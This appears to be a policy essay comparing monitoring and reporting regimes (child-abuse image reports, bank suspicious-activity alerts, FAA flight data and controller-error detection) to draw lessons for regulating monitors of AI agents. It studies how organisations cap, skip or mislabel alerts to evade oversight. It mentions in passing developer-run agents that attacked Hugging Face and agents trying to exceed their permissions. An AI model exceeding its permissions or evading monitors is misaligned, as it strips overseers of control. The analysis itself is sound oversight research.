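The problem predates Amazon's scanner. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and police were already struggling to tell which ones involved a child in immediate danger. In 2025 NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Many others concerned copies of old material. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies submitted were unique.

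To investigate a report, police need to know at least where the offense happened. More than 10 percent of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information to determine this. NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, which usually contain enough for police to act on, and 4.5 million as informational, which contain too little or concern viral images. Those figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports received, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, and even a referral doesn't show that police acted.

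Figures for individual companies are more revealing:

- At Grindr, a dating app, the share of reports with any location information fell from 35 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025.
- More than 90 percent of xAI's reports at first contained too little about the user. The company later resubmitted them with more detail.
- When police gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they judged over 80 percent unusable, though officers may be likelier to comment on bad reports than on good ones.

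Meta acknowledges in its letter that in many countries the police can receive reports faster than they can assess them. When Meta expanded its scanning of Instagram in 2025, NCMEC and the police received many duplicate reports. Meta also blames part of the burden on a coding error at NCMEC, which sent low-priority reports straight to American task forces. Meta says that correcting the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45 percent. A recipient that wants more alerts therefore needs good software of its own, or its investigators may receive more than they can handle.

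Federal law sets no minimum for what a report must contain, as Grassley noted in a letter to NCMEC. A company can therefore meet its duty with a report that nobody can use. By August 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies in Grassley's inquiry had significantly improved their reporting, and it credited his intervention. Amazon, Grindr and xAI had begun to improve early in the year, before the inquiry opened in April, so it can't explain all of the change. The companies improved their reports without any new legal requirement.

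### Why Congress doesn't require companies to search

Congress could order companies to scan for these images, but the Constitution makes that risky. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private messages. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. If a law compelled the search, however, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government. Every scan would then be a government search without a warrant, and defendants could ask judges to exclude the images from their trials, which might let some offenders go free.

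*United States v. Ackerman*, which a federal appeals court in Denver decided in 2016, shows how close the present system already comes to that problem. AOL's software had matched one image attached to a customer's email. AOL forwarded the email and its four attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened all of them. The court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, and that by opening the email it had searched further than AOL had. But the courts later refused to exclude the evidence because they found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

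The ruling gives triage legal as well as practical value. Police can usually open a file without a warrant if a company employee has opened it first, because they learn nothing that the private search hadn't revealed. They may need a warrant if only software has flagged the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that police should have obtained a warrant before opening files that Google's software had matched to known images but nobody at Google had viewed. Other appeals courts have allowed police to rely on such matches. Sending police unreviewed alerts about chatbot users would raise the same dispute, and a classifier's guess about a conversation would be harder to defend than a match with a known image.

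West Virginia is suing Apple under consumer protection law, since federal law doesn't require the company to scan. The state's Attorney General calls Apple's failure to use available detection technology "a choice." A victory for the state would make it more expensive not to look. But if a court ordered Apple to scan iCloud, criminal defendants could again argue that the government had compelled the search.

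Whether the Fourth Amendment would also limit compulsory monitoring of AI depends on whose information the monitor examines. A law that made OpenAI scan every ChatGPT conversation for signs of crime would resemble a law that made AOL scan every email. Requiring a developer to monitor its own agents in a test environment would be more like requiring a chemical plant to install a gas detector, because an AI model has no Fourth Amendment rights and the test logs belong to the developer.

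The developer also has rights, because the Fourth Amendment protects business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A rule that sent every internal alert to a regulator automatically could meet a similar objection. Lawmakers might respond by letting developers contest the demand in advance, or by arguing that AI development is one of the closely regulated industries in which courts allow more inspection. The dispute would be about handing over the alerts rather than having to run the monitor.

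Agents that work for customers fall between these cases. An agent that sorts a law firm's email leaves logs full of the firm's and its clients' private messages, so a compulsory monitor of the agent would also search those messages. A monitor that recorded only the agent's attempts to exceed its permissions would reveal much less. American courts have sometimes accepted searches without a warrant when the main purpose was safety rather than prosecution, but compulsory AI monitoring has not been tested in court. Congress probably could require both monitoring and reporting for agents that a developer runs internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

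## Bank transaction alerts and suspicious activity reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments require American banks to look for signs of money laundering in their customers' transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. The Fourth Amendment is less of an obstacle to this requirement than to a similar one for private messages, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that it doesn't protect customers' interest in the records their banks keep. Banks are thus an example of how companies behave when failing to monitor is illegal, and two large ones still suppressed much of their monitoring for years.

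### From a transaction to a report

Banks monitor transactions with rules called scenarios. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes one at TD Bank that raised an alert when a personal account received two or more transfers totaling at least $10,000 within five business days. Other software scores each transaction by how unusual it is for that customer and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

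An investigator then reviews the alert and either closes it or prepares a suspicious activity report (SAR). According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank, a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve criminal proceeds, evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file the report after it first detects facts that may require one.

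The words "has reason to suspect" cover a bank that should have noticed something and didn't. FinCEN can also fine a bank for reckless disregard or willful blindness, without showing that anyone knew of a violation. Unlike an internet company under the law on abuse images, a bank can't avoid its duty to report by not monitoring.

The law also makes reporting fairly safe for banks. Section 5318(g)(3) of title 31 of the U.S. Code protects them from civil suits over their reports. Reports are also confidential, so a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one.

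Banks report cases to FinCEN after people have reviewed them, rather than sending raw alerts. When U.S. Bank reexamined old transactions that it had failed to monitor properly, 24,179 new alerts led to 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts. The ratio at other banks may be quite different.

A second kind of report is closer to external routing. Banks must report every customer whose cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. The government sets that threshold, so a bank can't raise it to save work, although customers sometimes split deposits to stay below it. Lawmakers would find it much harder to set one for AI monitors, because a score of 0.80 from one company's classifier may correspond to 0.60 from another's.

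### The alerts U.S. Bank capped

U.S. Bank began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. On the vendor's advice, it set the scoring part of the program to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of one for every transaction above a given score. It then cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six of its 22 scenarios that usually raised the most. These details come from a statement of facts in the *Form 8-K* (2018) of U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent company, which accepted the statement as accurate.

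Under a cap, the score needed to raise an alert goes up as traffic grows. If the number of transactions doubles and the mix stays the same, the cutoff for the 500 highest scores rises, and some transactions that would have raised an alert the year before no longer do. U.S. Bank also limited the work in other ways. Once an account had triggered a scenario, it could not trigger another alert for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. In June 2013 a report on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

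The bank knew its alerts were missing suspicious activity because it ran below-threshold tests. Investigators took a sample of transactions that had fallen just short of raising an alert and reviewed them as if they had raised one. The threshold is low enough if hardly any of these transactions warrant a report. By October 2009 the bank had tested 47 that year, and 17 led to reports. An internal memo gave the rate as 26 percent, but the correct figure is 36 percent. Two years later the rates for four scenarios averaged between 30 and 80 percent.

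These tests measure the chance that an alert is real (q in the threshold formula) at the point where the bank stopped looking. A bank that ignores cases with a 36 percent chance of being reportable is acting as if finding a reportable case were worth less than the cost of three investigations.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The minutes gave a false reason, that most of the customers in question would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The bank's small sample suggested that fewer than half would. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the lack of staff because he knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to see them.

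A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in 2012 and ordered the bank to end its cap on scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the cap with a fixed score threshold, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, as the cap had. The caps on scenarios stayed until 2014. An inspector who had asked only whether the scoring system used a threshold would not have learned that the bank had set it to keep the number of alerts about the same.

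OCC examiners had repeatedly warned the bank not to base its monitoring on staffing levels. In 2008 and 2010, they received documents that mentioned monthly alert targets and included results of below-threshold tests. But the practice came to light only in 2014, after the OCC assigned an examiner who had once worked at the bank. Regulators with regular access to the bank missed suppressed monitoring for years, so regulators of AI developers would probably miss it too.

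U.S. Bank later reviewed six-month samples of its past transactions and filed the 2,121 late reports, which covered about $719 million. Its parent company paid $613 million in penalties: $453 million to the Justice Department, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. These penalties were not only for the caps, because the Justice Department's case also concerned the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a payday lender who laundered money through his accounts. FinCEN also penalized Michael LaFontaine, a former executive who it says ignored warnings about the caps from subordinates and regulators.

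### The transactions TD Bank left out

TD Bank's main failure was leaving whole types of transactions out of its monitoring. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank's automated system didn't cover 92 percent of transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. It excluded most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles payroll deposits and many bill payments. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* puts the unmonitored share at 74 percent by value. Many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk.

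TD employees had pointed out the gaps. In 2012 some proposed a monitoring scenario for domestic clearing-house transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. Between 2017 and 2021 staff proposed six new scenarios, and the bank implemented none. FinCEN's order gives these and many other examples, though TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

The bank also made avoiding false alarms its main priority. At one meeting on monitoring transfers to high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms, so staff could remove a country from the monitoring list but not add one. For one set of cash machine scenarios, adding every high-risk country would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250 percent.

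Some of TD's monitoring was unlikely to produce alerts. After TD launched Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, it added Zelle payments to the $10,000 scenario described above, which it had designed for wire transfers. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender would have had to use a month's allowance within a week to trigger the alert. TD repeatedly cited such scenarios to at least one regulator as evidence that it monitored Zelle. A rule requiring only that a monitor exist would have accomplished little here, because TD already had one.

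Criminals exploited these gaps. One network moved more than $400 million through TD, much of it in cash, and its leader gave gift cards to bank employees. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and its penalties from all agencies totaled about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). FinCEN found that TD had failed to file reports on about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

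### Fear of reports or the cost of triage

Lawmakers could respond with stronger legal protections if these banks suppressed alerts because they feared the consequences of reporting. Those protections would help little if the banks were instead avoiding the cost of reviewing alerts, and lawmakers would then do better to require adequate staffing or make triage cheaper.

Most of the evidence suggests that the banks limited monitoring to save money. FinCEN says U.S. Bank kept its caps because they allowed it to employ fewer people. The bank had about 30 investigators for much of the period, and by 2018 it had 228 employees whose duties included investigating alerts. TD's executives praised themselves for running the program within a "flat cost paradigm". In 2018 TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and when it later tested a system that covered more transactions, it estimated it would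 need almost three times as many staff. Both banks skimped on monitoring even though they had immunity from customers' lawsuits throughout.

Besides taking staff time, filing reports could lose TD customers, because the bank considered closing an account after a certain number of reports. Its sales team said the cash deposits of one group of customers, who claimed to trade in precious metals, made the relationship "so lucrative". But FinCEN emphasizes budgets far more than any wish to keep such customers.

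U.S. Bank capped alerts to save money, but fear explains a different part of its behavior. It stopped the below-threshold tests mainly because they kept producing evidence of a problem it wasn't going to fix. Its chief compliance officer also rebuked the new anti-money-laundering officer for putting concerns about monitoring in an email, and removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The bank hid from its regulator that it limited alerts to fit its staffing, rather than hiding any particular suspicious transaction.

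Protecting test results from use in enforcement might have kept the tests going, but the bank would still have lacked the staff to act on them. The OCC received some results in 2008 and 2010, but the caps didn't come to light until 2014. A regulator that receives results would also have to act on high rates in them, for instance by ordering the bank to lower its thresholds. An AI regulator that received every alert but no below-threshold results would know even less than the OCC did, because the alerts wouldn't show what the developer had chosen to ignore.

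Sending alerts directly to regulators could even relieve a company of triage by moving the work to the government, as Amazon did for a time with its matches from AI training data. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. If they had sent FinCEN every alert instead, and all had U.S. Bank's ratio of 11 alerts per report, FinCEN would have received more than 50 million alerts. It would have had to review them knowing less about the customers than the banks do.

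Both cases come from enforcement files, however, which are biased toward this explanation. Prosecutors can quote an understaffed department's budgets and memos. If a bank avoided a monitor on its lawyers' advice, the only records might be privileged documents, which prosecutors usually can't see.

### Why too many reports can carry too little information

Banks and similar institutions filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997 and about 650,000 in 2007. The total reached 4.6 million in 2023, but that figure also includes reports from other businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters. Growth alone doesn't show that the reports have become weaker, because the number of transactions has also increased and software has improved.

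Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how more reports can give the government less information. In his model, a bank monitors transactions but is never certain which are criminal. The government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate, and it fines the bank for laundering it failed to report. Because a needless report brings no fine, a higher fine makes the bank also report transactions that are less suspicious, and the strong cases become harder to pick out.

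An invented example shows the steps. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, 100 of which are laundering. Its monitoring sorts them into three groups:

- 100 look very suspicious, and 50 of these are laundering.
- 900 look slightly odd, and 40 of these are laundering.
- 9,000 look normal, and 10 of these are laundering.

Each report costs the bank $500 to prepare, and there is a one in ten chance that the government will discover any laundering the bank doesn't report. The fine is $100,000, so each unreported case costs the bank $10,000 on average. The bank therefore files a report when the chance of laundering exceeds $500/$10,000, or 5 percent, which is true only of the very suspicious group. Suppose the government can investigate 100 transactions and can't tell one report from another.

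| Fine per missed case | Reports | Laundering cases found in 100 investigations | What monitoring saves the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 50 | $450,000 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 9 | $3.5 million |
| $10 million | 10,000 | 1 | $0 |
| $1 million, plus a fee of $4,500 per report | 100 | 50 | $4.5 million |

With a $1 million penalty, the bank also reports the slightly odd group, and investigators find 9 cases instead of 50. At $10 million it reports everything, so investigators do no better than by choosing transactions at random. The bank also has no reason to monitor, because it would file the same 10,000 reports without examining any transactions. A severe enough penalty for missed cases can therefore produce both the over-reporting that Diab predicts and the reduced monitoring that Lior predicts.

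Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Either can restore the 100 useful reports in this example, but the fee gives the bank more reason to monitor. The bank would pay at most $450,000 for a monitoring system with the low fine. If the fine stayed high and the fee were added, it would pay up to $4.5 million, because monitoring lets it avoid both large fines and needless fees. Setting the fee would be difficult in practice, since too high a fee would also suppress useful reports.

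A reporting fee resembles k, the cost of a false alarm in the threshold model, except that the bank pays it on good reports too. Such a fee would further reduce monitoring by an AI developer that already monitors too little, but it could improve the reports from one that reports everything to avoid blame. A regulator would need to know which problem it had before deciding whether to make reporting cheaper or more expensive.

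The model overstates the problem in one respect, because a real suspicious activity report describes what happened, so investigators can rank reports and ignore weak ones. Raw alerts would be closer to the model, particularly if they carried only a score.

Evidence from Europe suggests that pressure on banks need not make their reports useless. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections with those of banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. One possible reason is that inspectors examine a bank's whole system, while the fines in Takáts's model punish individual failures to report. In the Netherlands, where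 regulators relied more on informal cooperation than on sanctions, the number of reports fell and their quality improved during the 2000s.

### The effort to reduce low-value reports

American regulators have recently tried to reduce the work banks put into weak cases. In October 2025 they published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports. FinCEN (2025) quoted a Treasury official who said the government wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". According to the answers, as published by the credit union regulator NCUA (2025), banks need not separately review a customer after filing a report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. They also need not document a decision not to file, and cash transactions near the $10,000 limit don't by themselves require a report.

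In the threshold model, reducing the paperwork for false alarms encourages a bank to set more sensitive thresholds. But if a bank keeps no record of why it closed an alert, an examiner will find it harder to tell careful triage from inadequate triage like U.S. Bank's of its wire transfers.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programs, which it says would let banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). According to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), the rule would reserve significant penalties for systemic or otherwise serious failures to carry out a program. Banks that fail to set up a proper program would get no such leniency. The change resembles Takáts's advice to lower fines, since a bank would have less to fear from an isolated miss. The caps at U.S. Bank and the gaps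 at TD would probably still count as systemic, because they lasted for years and affected much of the banks' monitoring.

The proposal contains no reporting fee and leaves the requirements for suspicious activity reports unchanged (K2 Integrity, *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*). Another FinCEN proposal, from November 2026, covers only how banks identify the owners of corporate customers (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026).

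The April proposal could also affect below-threshold tests. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, FinCEN would not consider a bank's program "reasonably designed" if the bank's testing revealed that an activity was high-risk and the bank did nothing about it. That would penalize banks for ignoring bad results, but it would also give them a reason to avoid finding them. Banks must already arrange independent testing of their programs, which makes such results harder to avoid. But a bank could still test its staff training and paperwork thoroughly while rarely sampling the transactions just below its thresholds.

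## Aviation: protected flight data and automatic detection of controller errors

Airlines in the United States, unlike banks, can choose whether to run routine monitoring. Many analyze data from ordinary flights, and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has promised not to punish them for most of what they find. The FAA also runs the country's air traffic control, where managers at one large facility instead spent years avoiding evidence of their own controllers' mistakes.

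### Software that checks ordinary flights

A modern airliner records its altitude, heading, throttle settings and other measurements, sometimes hundreds of them. Investigators have long used these recordings after crashes. Under a program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines also collect them from routine flights. Software then checks the data for about 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as descending too fast on approach, according to *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The airline sets a threshold for each kind of event, and the software raises an alert, called an "exceedance", when an aircraft goes past it. A monitoring team at the airline then decides whether the exceedance was real and what caused it.

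One airline found that its aircraft descended too fast much more often at one American runway than at others. It concluded that air traffic control was bringing planes in too high, which forced pilots to come down steeply. The airline told the FAA, which changed the approach. The useful information was a pattern across many flights, which the airline could share without naming a pilot.

Airlines' agreements with pilots' unions generally rule out using Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) data for discipline. They also require the airline to remove identifying details as soon as possible, usually within seven days. In 1997 the FAA received no FOQA data, and its staff saw only combined trends, on the airlines' premises. This was nearly the opposite of sending alerts to a regulator, since the airlines kept the individual alerts.

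### Why American airlines held back

FOQA began in Europe and Asia. By December 1997 about 33 foreign airlines had such programs, but only four American ones did: United, US Airways, Continental and Alaska. GAO found that the main obstacle for the large American carriers was uncertainty about who else might use the data. Airlines and pilots feared that the FAA would use it to penalize them. Pilots also feared discipline from their employers. Both groups worried that journalists would obtain the data under the Freedom of Information Act if the FAA held copies, and that people suing an airline could demand it in court.

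The head of the FAA had already promised, in a February 1995 letter, not to use FOQA data in enforcement against participating airlines or their employees, but the agency was slow to turn the letter into a regulation. Its lawyers argued that it could not legally ignore data showing that an aircraft was unfit to fly or a pilot unqualified. Pilots' representatives replied that the FAA already had a rule against using cockpit voice recordings in enforcement, with no exceptions. Airline officials and a union representative said the delay was making it harder to reach agreements with some unions and endangering those signed by others.

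The fear of lawsuits had less evidence behind it. GAO found no case in which anyone had demanded FOQA data in court, though few American programs had existed for long. In two cases about similar safety records, federal courts had refused to recognize a general privilege for a company's self-criticism. One court limited how the plaintiffs could use the documents, and the other created a new, qualified privilege for reports made under an American Airlines safety program. Airlines couldn't know whether another court would follow either example.

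This history supports the argument that companies monitor less when reporting the results could hurt them. Foreign airlines were already using the technology, but American companies said they hesitated because of what others might do with the results. However, most of the evidence comes from interviews with airlines and unions that wanted legal protection and so had a reason to emphasize their fears.

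Cost also mattered. An FAA contractor estimated the yearly costs and savings of programs of different sizes, but the estimates were preliminary and GAO couldn't verify them.

| | 15 aircraft | 50 aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the program | $483,500 | $759,000 | $1,267,000 |
| Fuel savings | $145,800 | $486,000 | $972,000 |
| Engine maintenance savings | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
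| Savings from fewer accidents | $49,500 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Net savings | $11,800 | $892,000 | $2,035,000 |

With 15 aircraft, even a small legal cost would have made the program lose money. With 50, the airline could have paid nearly $900,000 a year in legal costs and still saved money, but only because the program also reduced spending on fuel and engines. The savings from fewer accidents covered little more than a fifth of the program's cost. An AI developer's monitors may have no comparable side benefit, so reporting costs could matter more in the decision to run them.

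The FAA decided not to make FOQA compulsory. The manager of its demonstration project expected that a mandate would stifle innovation, meet strong resistance and probably produce minimal compliance. The agency instead started a three-year, $5.5 million project and bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines.

### What the FAA promised

In 2001 the FAA turned its promise into a regulation, section 13.401 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use FOQA data in an enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A pilot who misjudges a landing, for example, would be protected. The exception is narrower than the one the FAA's lawyers had discussed in 1997.

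The regulation also covers more data than the 1995 letter did. Under the letter, the FAA could still use measurements that federal rules already required flight recorders to capture. The definition in LegalFix's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, which reproduces the regulation, includes data collected under existing rules if the airline makes it part of an approved program, so airlines could protect compulsory recordings in the same way as voluntary ones.

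In return, the FAA wanted information about trends. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), the proposal that led to the regulation, called for participating airlines to submit aggregate data, which the agency could use as a basis for new safety rules. For example, an airline might report that 4 in every 1,000 approaches to an airport were unstable, without identifying the flights. This protects individual pilots, but the monitoring results could still lead to a costly new rule for the industry.

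The protection applies only to programs that the FAA has approved. According to the FAA advisory circular *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, operators don't have to run a program, and those that do don't have to seek approval. To get approval, an airline must submit a plan for running the program, including finding and correcting safety problems. The FAA can therefore influence how an airline monitors without receiving its alerts.

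Separate rules protect flight data from public disclosure. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) protects information from approved voluntary programs under 14 CFR Part 193. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) amended that order and kept the protection. A federal statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also limits disclosure of FOQA data and of information that companies submit for safety management systems, including systems that a regulation requires. Lawmakers can therefore make monitoring compulsory and still keep its results confidential. But these rules restrict what the FAA may release, so they don't determine what an airline must give to someone who sues it.

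FOQA later became common among large American airlines. The 2001 regulation probably helped, but the FAA had also paid for some early equipment, the disclosure order followed two years later, and airlines gained experience with the fuel and maintenance savings. Comparing the number of programs before and after 2001 would therefore not isolate the regulation's effect.

The European Union requires airlines to run flight-data monitoring on airplanes with a maximum takeoff weight above 27,000 kilograms. Each airline runs its own program, which must be non-punitive. Airlines therefore cannot opt out of monitoring, but the individual alerts stay inside the company. China's aviation regulator is said to collect flight data centrally, which would be much closer to sending alerts outside the company. Comparing the alert limits that Chinese and European airlines set for the same type of aircraft would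 directly test whether outside reporting discourages monitoring, especially if the comparison also covered what happens to pilots after a flight exceeds a limit.

### Recordings that nobody played

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Near airports, the standard is generally 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. In the 2000s, the FAA called it an "operational error" when a controller let two aircraft get closer than 90 percent of the minimum.

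At that time the FAA's 20 en-route centers, which guide aircraft at high altitude, had software that detected these errors automatically. The other 504 facilities, airport towers and the approach facilities that guide aircraft near airports, relied on controllers and supervisors to report them. The centers handled about a quarter of air traffic operations but reported 684 errors in fiscal 2003, compared with 501 at all the other facilities. Relative to traffic, the centers reported about four times as many. The counts and the traffic share come from *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005), a report on the Dallas-Fort Worth approach facility by the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

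Some of the difference may be real, because high-altitude flying is different and the centers must keep aircraft 5 miles apart rather than 3. But pilots, neighboring facilities and other outsiders were the first to identify 22 percent of the errors at towers and approach facilities, compared with 4 percent at the centers. When outsiders are the first to find a large share of errors, it is one sign that a facility may not be looking hard enough.

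Supervisors at the Dallas-Fort Worth facility could use "playback tools" to reconstruct any incident from recorded radar and radio traffic. Beginning in about 1997, the facility's manager allowed them to use these tools only after a controller had admitted that separation between aircraft was, or might have been, lost. If the controller said that everything had been fine, the inquiry ended. In 2000 the manager put this rule in writing, ordering that staff should "IN NO CASE" use the recorded data until someone had declared an error.

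Anne Whiteman, who worked at Dallas-Fort Worth, complained several times. FAA headquarters confirmed two of the incidents she reported in 2002, but its investigator treated them as isolated cases and missed the policy behind them. The inspector general's investigation began in June 2004 after another complaint. On June 25 a new facility manager, who said she had not known about the restriction, ordered supervisors to use the recordings for every suspected error.

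The facility reported 2 errors between January 1 and June 24, 2004, and 36 from June 25 to the end of December. None of the 36 was in the highest severity category, but 28 were of moderate severity. Staff may have been more willing to report suspicions because investigators were present, so the new order might not account for the whole increase. But investigators also replayed recordings of 15 suspected errors from May and June that supervisors had dismissed, and found that 5 were real, which the controllers' accounts had not established.

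The evidence on motive is mixed. One supervisor said the former manager had told him that his performance ratings depended on the number of errors and employee grievances. The former manager gave investigators conflicting accounts. In one, he said an agreement with the controllers' union restricted the tools, but investigators found no such agreement. According to the facility's quality assurance manager, the former manager also didn't want to pay overtime for staff to review incidents. A scheme that gave controllers time off after 90 days without an error had little influence.

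National policy made the problem worse. The FAA required staff to report errors but prohibited them from searching recordings at random, so they could replay an incident only if they already suspected one. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it kept storing every agent's logs but let employees read them only after the agent's own team had admitted a problem.

### From missing errors to mislabeled ones

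After supervisors at Dallas-Fort Worth had to check the recordings, errors began to go uncounted at a later stage, when managers classified them. The DOT Office of Inspector General's second report titled *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007. They blamed 39 on pilots and called the other 23 "non-events," meaning that no loss of separation had occurred. Fifty-two of the 62 were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. In the other 10, an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination.

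Managers had some choice over which evidence to use. The facility's three radar sensors could give measurements that differed by as much as 300 feet for the same event. Managers sometimes used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that fed the controller's screen. In other cases they closed an investigation on the grounds that the controllers and pilots had coordinated properly, although the recordings showed that the coordination came after the aircraft were already too close.

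The pattern is hard to explain as honest mistakes. From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 incidents (25 percent) that Dallas-Fort Worth blamed on pilots should have been classified as controller errors. At other approach facilities, the figure was 14 of 533 (about 3 percent). Safety investigators from an FAA regional office had also told the managers that some of their classifications were obviously wrong.

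The inspector general concluded that the managers had probably acted intentionally but could not establish why. Two of them said they saw it as their job to find a way to avoid blaming the controller. The facility's quality assurance manager, who was supposed to check the classifications, reported to the managers who benefited from a low error count. In August 2007, during the investigation, the FAA named Dallas-Fort Worth its region's large approach facility of the year, and the number of errors was one of the criteria.

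Pay is a less certain explanation for unreported errors. In the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Incident Reporting Systems*, a study of the FAA's air traffic organization, an official says that tying managers' raises to error targets discouraged them from reporting errors. But the DOT Office of Inspector General found no evidence of this at Dallas-Fort Worth. Raises there depended on the whole agency meeting at least 27 of 30 targets, only one of which was reducing errors.

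At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for incidents that managers had misclassified. Other cases went to the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which pilots can report their own mistakes without fear of FAA enforcement. Inspectors assumed that the facility was right to blame the pilot and forwarded its report to the program without checking it. If the program's reviewers found that the pilot had done nothing wrong, they dropped the matter, and nobody asked Dallas-Fort Worth whether a controller was responsible, so controllers' errors could be missed.

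The FAA had promised two years of unannounced inspections after the first scandal, but it made the last one in June 2005. After that, its staff reviewed some radar data from Washington and Boston and asked the facility to fill in a self-assessment. Managers reported "100% compliance," which nobody verified.

Dallas-Fort Worth did not yet have full-time automatic detection in these years. A person still had to notice a possible error before managers checked the recordings, so some errors may have gone unnoticed, in addition to those that were mislabeled. But the case suggests that a company that can no longer prevent an alert could still mislabel it. A regulator that receives thousands of raw alerts might ask the developer to explain each one. Answers such as "expected test behavior" or "user error" would close many of them, so these labels would matter as much as the threshold for triggering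 an alert.

Outsiders need the underlying records to check such labels. The inspector general's team could reclassify the Dallas-Fort Worth events because it had radar and voice data for them. But the FAA normally had to keep radar data there for only 45 days, and investigators could not verify one suspected incident because the facility had already destroyed the data under that policy. An AI regulator that wanted to recheck a developer's explanations would similarly need the logs behind the alerts, long after the developer had closed those alerts.

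### How common the relabeling was

Automatic detection doesn't always lead to misclassification. In October 2007, during the second Dallas-Fort Worth investigation, two members of Congress asked whether other facilities were also misclassifying events. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) examined 372 events at 13 other facilities and found only three misclassifications.

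The most relevant results come from five en-route centers, where software reported lost separation. Auditors reviewed 143 alerts that staff had investigated and classified as something other than a controller's error. Only one classification was wrong, involving a minor loss of separation. The auditors chose the alerts by judgment rather than at random, and all dated from fiscal 2008, after headquarters had begun to check such decisions more closely. Even so, if automatic detection by itself pushed managers to disguise errors, the auditors would probably have found more than one wrong classification.

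Many alerts were false alarms. The software could flag military aircraft flying in formation, for instance, or pilots who were flying by sight and were responsible for keeping their own distance. Someone had to sort these alerts from real errors, and a dishonest manager could hide an error by classing it as a false alarm, though most managers evidently did not.

Unpredictable audits seem to have led facilities to find more of their own errors. Approach facilities had to review two hours of their own radar recordings each month, and during one six-month period these reviews found no errors at any facility. Headquarters then stopped announcing its audits in advance and began to audit some facilities more than once a year. In the next three months, the facilities found 10 errors and 3 minor losses of separation. These numbers are small, but the facilities were still reviewing two hours of radar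 recordings a month, and the main difference was that they no longer knew when someone would check their work.

### What happened when reporting became safer

In response to the second scandal, the FAA removed the manager and assistant manager at Dallas-Fort Worth in late April 2008 and said it would speed up automatic detection there, according to AIN's *Washington Report* (2008). It also announced that controllers could report their own mistakes without risk of penalty (The Washington Times, 2008).

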